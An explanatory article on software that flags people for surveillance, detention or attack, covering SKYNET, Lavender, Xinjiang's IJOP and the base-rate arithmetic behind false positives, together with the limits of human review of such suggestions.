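# Algorithmic suggestion of persons of interest in military targeting and detention

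## How a suggested person of interest reaches a decision-maker

Algorithmic suggestion of persons of interest uses software to direct soldiers, police or immigration officers to people they may then watch, arrest, detain or attack. The software searches records that agencies hold or can buy, such as phone logs, camera images and address files, and selects some of the people in them. Armies and police forces have long worked from lists of suspects, but software can now search the records of a whole population and produce the name of someone whom no informant, witness or investigator had suspected.

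A suggestion is any output that points an official to a person, vehicle or place for possible action. It may be a score, which is a number estimating how likely a claim about a person or address is to be true, or a flag, which marks whether a person meets a rule or exceeds a set score. The reviewer is the official who accepts or rejects the suggestion before anyone is detained or attacked.

### From records to action

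Sami, an invented example, repairs mobile phones in a town controlled by a foreign army. The process that ends with soldiers at his door starts with collecting records. The phone network logs which phone called which, when, and near which mast. Checkpoint cameras photograph his face and number plate, and a civil registry holds his address and the names of his relatives.

Software then links these records to a person. A call log contains a SIM card's number but no name, so some procedure has to determine that this card is Sami's. He got it from a cousin, and it is still registered in the cousin's name. He also tests customers' cards in his own phone. Depending on how the software links records, his file may now include a week of a stranger's calls. The later steps are unlikely to reveal this because they work from the file.

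The system then applies a rule or assigns a score. A rule might flag everyone who has changed handsets three times in a month. A score often comes from a model fitted to the records of people whom the army already regards as members of an armed group, and it rises the more a person's file resembles theirs. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes target lists of this sort, on which a person can appear because data on his daily habits correlates with that of other suspects. The model gives Sami a score of 0.87 because he swaps SIM cards all day and takes short calls from people all over town, as a courier does.

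That number has no effect until somebody sets a threshold, the score above which the system puts a person forward for action. Here the threshold is 0.80, and an engineer or a commander may have picked it months earlier with no particular person in mind. Some systems instead rank people and show, say, the top fifty, however weak the case against the fiftieth. The reviewer, a lieutenant in an office, sees a name, a photograph, the score and perhaps a few reasons. She does not see the cousin or the people who scored 0.79. Blanchard and Bruun observe that when software sets priorities, it influences which potential targets its users look at.

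The lieutenant can reject the suggestion, ask for more evidence or approve it. If she approves it, soldiers act and somebody records the outcome. A phrase such as "suspected member detained" can then stay in Sami's file even if someone later finds out that he repairs phones. The same file may go into the data for the next model.

### Four questions on one screen

Officials use software like this to answer at least four different questions. The answers tend to appear side by side on the same screen, which makes them easy to confuse.

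A face-recognition search suggests who a person is by comparing a photograph with a stored collection and returning a candidate list, the ranked set of most similar faces. Police detectives in the United States run such searches on pictures of unknown suspects, and some of the searches lead to arrests.

Whether a person is a member of a group, or a threat, is a separate question, and it is the one that a suspicion score addresses:

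- Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, marks people as suspected militants whom the army may then attack.
- SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency, scored phone users in Pakistan to give intelligence analysts leads on suspected couriers.
- The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, flags residents for questioning and detention.
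- The Risk Classification Assessment of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives officers a recommendation to detain or release someone whom they have already arrested.

Some systems help locate the person. According to Blanchard and Bruun, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a target they have already chosen is at a given place, and the alert can inform a strike. ELITE, a tool for ICE officers, scores how likely a person is to live at a certain address, and officers use it to choose where to make arrests.

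Image detection identifies objects in a picture, such as a truck, a launcher or a tent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how American commands use the Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data, to identify targets for strikes, including in the war against Iran. The paper also mentions Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends what to attack and that journalists associate mainly with buildings.

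A correct answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The checkpoint camera may identify Sami correctly while his suspicion score is wrong, in which case a perfect location score only helps soldiers find the wrong man faster. Or the suspicion score may be right about another man, who is a real courier, but he has lent his phone to his brother, so the alert goes off at the brother's house. A detector can recognise a pickup truck every time without identifying the driver.

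The errors also compound. If the identity, the suspicion and the location are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 times in 100 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If two of them rely on the same faulty phone record, their errors are not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the army runs its model over 1,000 people in Sami's town, 20 of whom are members of the armed group. The model scores 18 of the 20 above the threshold, along with 5% of the other 980. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that sorts people this way.

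| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not members | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The 49 people in the second row, including Sami, are false positives because the system suggested them but they are not members. The two members below the threshold are false negatives. The base rate, the share of the searched population who are members, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Precision, the share of suggested people who are members, is 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

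So the model sorts 949 of the 1,000 people correctly, which a salesman could fairly describe as 95% accuracy, and nearly three out of four of the people it suggests are the wrong people. There is no trick in this. Non-members outnumber members by 49 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is still a lot of people. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of members whom the system catches and *f* the share of non-members whom it wrongly suggests, then

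precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The same model would have a precision of about 82% in a group where 200 out of 1,000 people are members, but below 2% in a city where one person in 1,000 is a member. An accuracy figure from a test on one population therefore does not necessarily apply to another, and a figure without a base rate gives little idea of how many suggestions are wrong.

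Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.90, for example, the model might suggest only 12 members and 10 non-members. Precision would rise to 55% and Sami would drop off the list, but the army would miss eight members instead of two. Whoever sets the threshold has to judge how many wrong arrests or deaths are as bad as one missed fighter, which can't be determined statistically.

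Filling in the table also requires knowing who the 20 members are, which no army knows. In the field, people estimate precision by checking a sample of suggestions against other evidence, so the estimate can be no better than that evidence. It also depends on the definition of a member, since a wider definition reclassifies some false positives as correct suggestions.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

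Everything on the lieutenant's screen comes from a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends a decision that a human formally makes. Such systems can describe (filter and flag information), predict (where a unit will move) or recommend (whom or what to attack). Public debate often confuses them with autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) uses the US definition as an example of the standard view. Under that definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from its operator.

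An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call these the direct and indirect routes to harm, and they propose different remedies for each. Designers can limit a weapon's target types, area and duration of use beforehand, or give an operator the means to abort. The remedy for decision-support software depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

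Decision-support systems enter the targeting process earlier than autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase. Decision-support systems reportedly already nominate and rank targets in the second, and they can also help to track people in the third and estimate damage in the fourth. The software may have nominated a person days before anyone launches a weapon at them.

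The boundary is less firm than the definitions imply, because the same machine can fall on either side of it depending on its settings and its operators' orders. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly fly an entire mission on its own, but its operators have had to make the final decision on each target.

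Most of the dedicated rules apply to weapons rather than to the software that puts people on lists. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. An ordinary guided bomb does not become an autonomous weapon when software nominates the person it is dropped on and an officer approves the nomination. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

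In international talks in September 2026, governments agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons based on what a system can do without intervention by its human operator. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of one session, the chair of the expert group said that a system still counts as autonomous if people choose only a category of targets and the system picks the individual targets within it. The chair distinguished this from a case in which personnel have themselves identified a particular formation. In November the parties gave the experts two more years to work out an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A list of names that an officer has to approve fits poorly into these talks, and Blanchard and Bruun leave open whether states should add decision-support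 systems to them or start a separate process.

### How much the human checks

Officials often respond to concerns about such software by saying that a human makes the decision. This establishes who gives approval, but not what that person looked at, how long they took, or whether they could realistically have refused.

US policy contains no requirement for a "human in the loop", as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often cite one. Under the policy directive, weapons should allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revised targeting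 doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. In the doctrine, the Pentagon foresees a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both descriptions could be accurate, because "in the loop" can cover many levels of human involvement.

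In Sami's town, the lieutenant has 67 files to review. This takes her more than 22 hours at twenty minutes each, or a little over an hour at one minute each, and the log shows 67 human decisions either way. Suppose she works hard, throws out 30 of the 49 false positives and keeps every real member. She still passes on 37 names, 19 of them wrong. People who work with automated advice tend to rely on it more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this tendency, called automation bias, can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious mistakes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) stresses that the humans who use a system must still comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful.

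The evidence she checks matters as much as the time she spends checking it. If she opens the call log and sees many short calls and many SIM cards, the score of 0.87 will make sense to her, but the score came from that same log. To corroborate the suggestion, she needs evidence that derives from neither the suggestion nor the data behind it. An intercepted conversation might provide this, or a witness who did not know that Sami was on a list. A second program that reads the same phone records would not, even if it also gave Sami a high score.

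## Scoring people by their resemblance to known suspects

Sami's 0.87 is a learned suspicion score. A fitting procedure compared the phone records of known suspects with those of ordinary residents and found patterns that separate the two groups. Nobody wrote a description of a courier into the model. Intelligence agencies are drawn to such scores because they can pick out someone who has never phoned a suspect.

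One of the few detailed public accounts is *SKYNET* (2015), a deck of twenty slides that analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in June 2012 and Edward Snowden later leaked. The analysts were looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They asked whether they could use a handful of couriers' phones to find others that "behave similarly". They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, rather than tracing outwards from known suspects' call lists.

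The NSA scored 55 million selectors, in this case phone numbers paired with SIM cards, though most accounts describe them as 55 million people. Because one person may use three SIM cards and a family may share one, the number of people scored is unknown.

### From phone records to a row of numbers

The NSA used seven selectors that it attributed to couriers as positive examples. For negative examples, the analysts drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. Engineers call such labelled data the "ground truth", and Amoore argues in *Doubtful Algorithms* that a model's claim to truth depends entirely on it. If the army's list of couriers includes a few phone repairers, a model that suggests Sami is working correctly when judged by that list, the only standard available. The same applies to Lavender's training data and to any label that came from an earlier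 suggestion.

Software then turns each phone's log into features, which are numbers that it can compare across phones. The NSA used 80 features. One was the number of different masts that a phone had connected to, and on this measure the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistanis. Another was the daily volume of incoming calls. Sami's month might become 41 masts, six SIM cards, 30 incoming calls a day and two nights away from home, with no record of the reasons for any of them.

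A second NSA deck on the programme, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists more cues that analysts considered suspicious, including low phone use, incoming calls only, excessive swapping of SIM cards or handsets, frequent powering down and overnight trips. The deck also advises analysts to check for people who share handsets. An agency can measure these behaviours and uses them as proxies for something it can't measure. A phone that is often switched off, for example, may belong to a courier avoiding tracking or a farmer with nowhere to charge it.

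The simplest way to score everyone else is to average the known couriers' rows and measure how far each phone's row is from that average. The NSA tried this first, but the threshold that flagged half of the couriers also flagged 20% of the random phones. At that rate, the method would flag 11 million of 55 million phones.

### How a random forest produces a score

The analysts did much better with a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

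A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. To build one, software tries a question for every feature and cut-off, such as "more than 35 masts in a month?", and keeps the one that best separates the labelled couriers' phones from the others. It repeats the search within each of the two groups, and stops when a group contains only one kind of phone or is too small to divide. To classify a new phone, the software follows the answers to one of the final groups and assigns that group's most common label.

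A single tree tends to fit its examples too closely. If two of the known couriers happened to switch off their phones on Thursdays, the tree may well include a question about Thursdays. A random forest reduces this problem as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled phones with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Build a tree on that sample, but at each question let the software choose only from a few randomly picked features, say 9 of the 80.
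3. Repeat this several hundred times, which gives several hundred different trees.
4. Run every unlabelled phone through all the trees. Its score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

If 435 of 500 trees classify Sami's phone as a courier's, his score is 0.87. The Thursday pattern appears in only some of the trees and has little effect on his score, whereas a pattern that most of the couriers share appears in nearly all the trees.

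Sami's score of 0.87 is the share of trees that classified him as a courier, not the probability that he is one. The same trees would give him the same score in a country with ten couriers as in one with ten thousand. Amoore's broader complaint is that people can't tell from a single number between 0 and 1 how many adjustable choices went into it. She interviewed designers of border-control software and describes how they change a model's internal weights and watch its risk scores move towards or away from a target value. The officer who receives the score does not see these adjustments.

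### The NSA's own test

To test the forest, the analysts held out each courier's phone in turn, trained on the other couriers' phones and the random phones, and checked how high the held-out phone scored. They reported the share of random phones that scored above the threshold at which the forest misses half of the couriers. They also ran the forest on all 55 million phones and counted how many of the top scorers the agency had already "tasked", meaning selected for surveillance.

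| Method | Random phones above the threshold | Already tasked, top 100 | Already tasked, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, extra examples | 0.008% | 6 | 21 |

To find the extra examples in the last row, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers from the matching reports, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns.

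The top 500 phones included 21 that the agency had tasked for surveillance. Fewer than one would be expected by chance, so the forest had clearly found some pattern, and the analysts concluded that they were "on the right track". But the agency was not watching the other 479 phones, and the slides don't show how many of those belonged to undiscovered couriers and how many to other people, such as bus drivers. The tasked phones did not necessarily belong to couriers either. According to The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, the visible part of the list includes members of Pakistan's intelligence service and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist".

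### From an error rate to a number of people

The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people that a system misidentifies. Judging how good a rate of 0.18% or 0.008% is also requires the base rate and the share of real terrorists that the system identifies. Schneier's 2006 blog post, *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, quotes Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, on the need for these three numbers. Rudmin adds that everyone at the NSA certainly knows the theorem that connects them.

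Precision follows from these numbers just as it did for Sami's town. Suppose that 1,000 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers. That is purely an assumption, because the slides contain no estimate. The model finds half of them, which is 500. At a false-positive rate of 0.18% it also suggests about 99,000 other phones, and precision is 500 out of 99,500, or 0.5%. At 0.008% it suggests about 4,400 others, and precision is 500 out of 4,900, or about 10%. The assumed number of couriers matters a great deal:

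| Couriers' phones among 55 million | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

A model that wrongly suggests only eight phones in 100,000 can still be wrong about nine in ten of the phones it suggests, because so few phones belong to couriers. With 1,000 couriers, the odds that a phone is a courier's start at 1 to 54,999. A score above the threshold multiplies those odds by the share of couriers' phones found divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.5/0.00008, or 6,250. That is strong evidence by almost any standard, but it only raises the odds to about 1 to 9.

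For half of the suggestions to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one phone in 110,000. The NSA could not have measured a rate that low on 100,000 random phones, because a sample of that size would produce fewer than one false positive on average.

Even a small error rate also produces many false positives when agencies screen air passengers. The Intercept (2018) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security was paying the company DataRobot for models that flag high-risk passengers in under a second. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the European Union's screening of passenger records would produce 500,000 false positives a year at an assumed accuracy of 99.9%. The EU's top court has ruled that this screening may not, in general,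 use self-learning systems. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues also surveyed 1,550 Finnish adults, who accepted a false-positive rate of 14.7% for air travel. Finns' unusually high trust in their authorities may explain this, or perhaps few respondents pictured how many passengers that would be.

Searching a smaller pool improves precision. After the attacks in Manchester and London in 2017, an official inquiry called for a better algorithm to find high-risk individuals among 20,000 "closed subjects of interest", people the security services had stopped investigating. If 100 of them were dangerous and a model performed as well as the worse of the two SKYNET forests, its precision would be about 58%. It would probably perform worse, because former suspects resemble current suspects much more than random phone users do, and more of them would score highly by mistake.

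### Why the stated rates are weak evidence

All these calculations take the NSA's rates at face value, and there are several reasons not to.

Both rates rest on very small counts. Half of seven couriers is three or four, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between roughly 10% and 90%. The false positive rate of 0.008% corresponds to eight phones out of 100,000. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about four to about fifteen per 100,000, which would mean roughly 1,900 to 8,700 false positives across 55 million phones. The test may also overstate the false positive rate, because if there really are 1,000 couriers, one or two of the random phones probably belong to them, and any that score highly are counted as mistakes.

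The couriers in the test also came from the same group as those in the training data. The slides show that the phones linked to al-Qaeda's leadership mostly clustered together on the 80 features, so finding the seventh phone from the other six shows that the seven resemble one another. A courier for a different network, who drives other roads and never swaps his SIM card, might score close to zero, and the test could not reveal this.

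In a related criticism that became well known, Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told the technology site Ars Technica that the NSA's assessment of the model's fit was worthless if it had trained and tested the model on the same records. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) went further and reported that the agency did not appear to have tested SKYNET on new data. That is wrong about the couriers, because the analysts held each one out, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* correctly describes. Ball's criticism may still apply to the random phones. The analysts trained the model on 100,000 of them and reported error rates on 100,000 "test selectors", without specifying whether these were different phones. If they were the same ones, the forest had already been trained to classify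 them as innocent, and its false-positive rate on new phones would be higher than the reported rate.

The improvement from 0.18% to 0.008% is especially suspect because the analysts chose the extra examples partly for their travel patterns, which are what the model measures. Some of those examples may also be mislabeled, since a phone number in a report about a courier could belong to his landlord. The extra examples made the results slightly worse on another measure, the average inverse rank of the held-out phones, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14.

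The false-positive rate also depends on which people are used as the comparison group. The average-courier method produced errors of 10% to 20% in early experiments, and it did much worse when the analysts restricted the comparison to phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A rate averaged over the country can also hide much higher rates for lorry drivers, phone traders and others whose work looks like a courier's.

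More data may not prevent false alerts. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that monitors 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and so matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is practically zero, but any 15 are enough to be flagged. The number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which implies that the system would flag 0.0226% of innocent people, or 226 in a city of a million.

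Pollanen's model counts matches, whereas a random forest learns which combinations matter, so his figures do not carry over to SKYNET. His model does show that greater exposure can sharply raise the risk of a false alert. If a man's work takes him past more of the places on the list, and his chance of each match is 0.75% instead of 0.5%, his mean number of matches rises by half to 7.5, and his risk of a false alert rises about 45-fold to about 1%.

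### The journalist on the slide

Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The analysts claimed only that this phone scored highest within that group, but some later accounts, including *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017), state that SKYNET gave Zaidan the highest probability of anyone.

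Their slide labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden in person several times and had received recordings from him, one delivered by a man with a half-covered face. Peter Bergen, a journalist who has also interviewed bin Laden, called Zaidan first-class and said that by such a standard any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. Files from bin Laden's compound show that bin Laden discussed questions for a documentary by Zaidan and worried that somebody might be tracking journalists who came to meet him.

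The high score may have measured Zaidan's behaviour quite accurately. A reporter who covers al-Qaeda visits the same cities as its couriers and sometimes meets the same people, and call records do not show why he went. But SKYNET probably did not create the suspicion. The slide shows a number from TIDE, the US government's database of people with suspected links to terrorism, and The Intercept infers that a file on Zaidan already existed. The presentation contains no evidence for the designation, and the NSA declined to explain it. An analyst who saw the score beside the watch-list number might have taken each as support for the other, although nobody outside the government knows whether the earlier file was based on the same kind of phone data.

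### The dispute over drone strikes

Ars Technica claimed in a February 2016 headline that the SKYNET program "may be killing thousands of innocent people". The article based this claim on the error rates and the history of American drone strikes in Pakistan. A rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones gives 99,000 mislabelled people, and Ball considered the real rate likely to be worse. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* made the same claim, while *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* gave the 99,000 figure but left open whether any strikes had followed.

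Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that it was unclear whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets. Gerwitz (2016) agreed with him in the blog post *Bureaucratic Agency* and called the Ars Technica headline sensationalist. The slides largely support Robbins, since they describe no strike and mention no action other than surveillance. The second deck lists the courier model among other analytic tools, and a "human in the loop" evaluates and prioritises the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also considers it unlikely that officials selected targets with SKYNET alone, and more likely that metadata was one of several sources.

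The figure of 99,000 is the number of phones that would exceed one particular threshold, and nothing in the slides suggests that the NSA ever drew up such a list. The analysts looked at the top 500. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted between 2,438 and 3,942 deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan from June 2004 to February 2015, so SKYNET could have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people only if it accounted for most of those deaths. Yet in June 2012, eight years into the strikes, its analysts were still calling their results preliminary.

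A score may still have contributed to somebody's death. The NSA refused to answer The Intercept's questions about how it uses information on the people SKYNET identifies. A tool for finding leads determines whom analysts start to investigate, so a man may have come to their attention only because of his travel and his SIM cards, even if they later gathered other intelligence on him. Records of the dead are of little help because, as Just Security notes, US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". No public document traces individual phones from their score through surveillance to a strike, which would be necessary to settle the question.

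## Mass detention from fixed rules in Xinjiang

Police can also flag people using software that doesn't learn from examples of known suspects. An official writes a condition, such as using a phone registered to somebody else, and the software searches the records for everyone who meets it. That condition would flag Sami regardless of his calling pattern, because his SIM card is still in his cousin's name.

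A flag of this kind is usually accurate in a narrow sense, since Sami does use his cousin's card. Any error is in the assumption that people who use other people's cards are dangerous. The software can apply that assumption to a whole population without anyone testing it first, whereas the NSA at least tested its courier model.

The best-documented system of this type is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, which police began using around 2016. By credible estimates, the authorities held up to a million of the region's roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. When Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the platform, most residents did not know it existed.

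### Taking the police app apart

Officers communicate with the IJOP through a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018, engaged Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to disassemble it, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The investigators recreated many of the app's screens from its code and inferred others that would not display. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they saw blank forms and menus but no real person's file. Someone familiar with the app in use recognised the screenshots.

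This is strong evidence of what officers had to enter and report, but weaker evidence of how the central system selected people. Much of the system appeared to run on simple if-then rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, officers should investigate the driver. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the system also used statistical models. Yang (2019), in *The role of AI in China’s crackdown on Uighurs*, wrote that AI helped feed data into the platform, for instance through face-recognition cameras, but found no evidence of a larger role.

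Later leaks complicate this picture slightly. According to The Independent, freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, and worked with the Associated Press to verify them. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that Landasoft's software powered the IJOP and tagged people's files with labels such as "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people and computed risk scores, often out of 100, deducting points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. People chose the factors and the deductions, so these scores are still written rules. If each factor deducted ten points (an invented figure), a bearded Uyghur man of thirty would start at 70 before anyone considered what he had done.

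The app has officers record a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, political affiliation, religious status, bank account, relatives and car. In some situations they must also say whether the person belongs to one of 36 problematic "person types". The central system adds data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, petrol stations and parcel deliveries. Equipment at some checkpoints also reads the identifiers of passing phones without their owners' knowledge. The Intercept (2021) analysed a leaked police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, and found text messages, call records, banking records and reports from neighbourhood informants.

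### Rules and missions

The platform assigns work to officers as "investigative missions". An officer receives an alert with a person's name, identity number, phone number and supposed problem. The officer investigates, often by visiting or questioning the person or a relative, and selects an explanation from a menu. The officer then reports whether the person seems suspicious and needs further police investigation. Several of the menus survive in the app's code:

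| What the system detected | Some explanations an officer could select |
|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | New appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, no explanation |
| An identity card that has gone "off-grid" | Work elsewhere, school, hospital, criminal detention, political education, whereabouts unclear |
| A vehicle that has gone "off-grid" | Under repair, unused, lent to someone, sold, outside Xinjiang |
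| A flagged person at a checkpoint who has left their registered area | Business, school, no reasonable explanation |

The second row suggests that the authorities had connected their own records poorly. When the state put someone in a camp, the platform could lose track of him and send an officer to find out where he was.

Other triggers included staying abroad "too long", using any of 51 network tools such as WhatsApp, and donating to mosques. The app also treated avoiding the front door and not socialising with neighbours as suspicious. Most of the rules do not mention ethnicity or religion, and Human Rights Watch found that many of the behaviours are not crimes in China. For example, no Chinese law limits how long a citizen may stay abroad.

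Under some rules, the app has officers investigate people because a relative has opened a new phone account, left the country three days earlier or used a dead person's documents. Such rules can multiply the number of flags. If one person in 100 opens a phone account in a given month and each has five relatives, the rule could flag up to five more people in every 100, even though they opened no account themselves.

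A written rule can also contain a threshold. In June 2017, officials searched for people who had opened and closed an account with the same identity card at least three times since September 2015. They found 4,122, according to the Xinjiang Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), one of a series of leaked bulletins on the platform's results. Someone set the threshold at three rather than two or five, which determined how many people local police had to examine.

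### The reasons on the Aksu List

In 2020, Radio Free Asia gave Human Rights Watch a leaked spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees". It lists more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture whom officials had sent to camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes how researchers checked it. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on it as close relatives. Two of nearly 200 identity numbers matched an official blacklist, and 14 of 27 Chinese phone numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu.

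Most entries give a reason for the detention in a sentence or two. Common reasons were a person's relationships, communications or travel with someone the authorities already suspected. Others included studying the Quran without permission, having too many children, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being born after 1980. One man had failed to pay rent on his land. One woman had been to Kashgar once and spent one night in Hotan, both in 2013.

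Officials recorded terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of the people on the list. Four in five of those were only related to someone who had downloaded or shared forbidden material or whom police had detained on such grounds. Officials accused the rest, roughly 40 people or about 2% of the list, of downloading or sharing such material themselves, but accused none of them of committing or plotting violence.

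Among the people it helped to detain, the system therefore had very low precision as a means of finding terrorists. Officials could still have counted almost every case as correct, because they were also looking for "untrustworthy" people, and anyone who met a rule could fall into that category. The list can't show how often officials cleared people, since it contains only those they detained.

One entry shows most of how a flag led to a detention. It records that a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and gives their length to the second. The recorded reason for her detention is "links to sensitive countries". Researchers called the number and reached her sister.

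Officials had already decided that contact with certain countries was suspicious. The software then found the four calls, so no person had to pick out Ms. T. Police questioned her about her sister around the time they detained her. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that, in the early period, the village committee and police usually took a person into custody once an evaluator had labelled them suspicious. Prosecutors and courts appear to have had no part in these detentions, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest. The spreadsheet has no column for the official who made the decision. Ms. T's sister later heard that she was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

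### One week in June 2017

The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the fullest figures on what happened to people after the platform flagged them. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent local governments in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". By the end of that week, officials had sent 15,683 of them (64.2%) to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and placed 706 (2.9%) in criminal detention. They put another 2,096 (8.6%) under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 (22.6%) as "temporarily unable to be detained". These figures do not account for the remaining 419 (1.7%).

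There is no category for people whom officials cleared. Even if officials cleared all 419, they would have rejected fewer than one suggestion in 50. Excluding those 419 and the people listed as unable to be detained, 89% were sent to a camp or criminal detention. Only one person entered criminal detention for every 22 sent to a camp, so few cases would have had to satisfy even the rules of criminal procedure.

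The results also differed greatly between prefectures:

| Prefecture | Flagged | "Education and training" | Criminal detention | Detained in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 (75%) | 542 (17%) | 92% |
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 (68%) | none listed | 68% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 (55%) | 79 (3%) | 58% |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 737 (28%) | 85 (3%) | 32% |

The prefectures' flag counts add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, so at least one figure is wrong. An error of that size can't explain the gap between Hotan and Kezhou. Perhaps the flagged people in Hotan matched more serious rules, or more of those in Kezhou had moved away. Local officials may also have treated the same kinds of flag differently.

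Many of the problems that officials reported resembled those in Sami's file. Some phones were not in their users' real names, people carried other people's identity documents, and some documents belonged to the dead. The Party command called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered prefectures to pursue them, although these problems might have been reasons to distrust the data. It criticised local officials for mediocre handling, and the senior official Zhu Hailun added a handwritten note calling for more intensive examinations.

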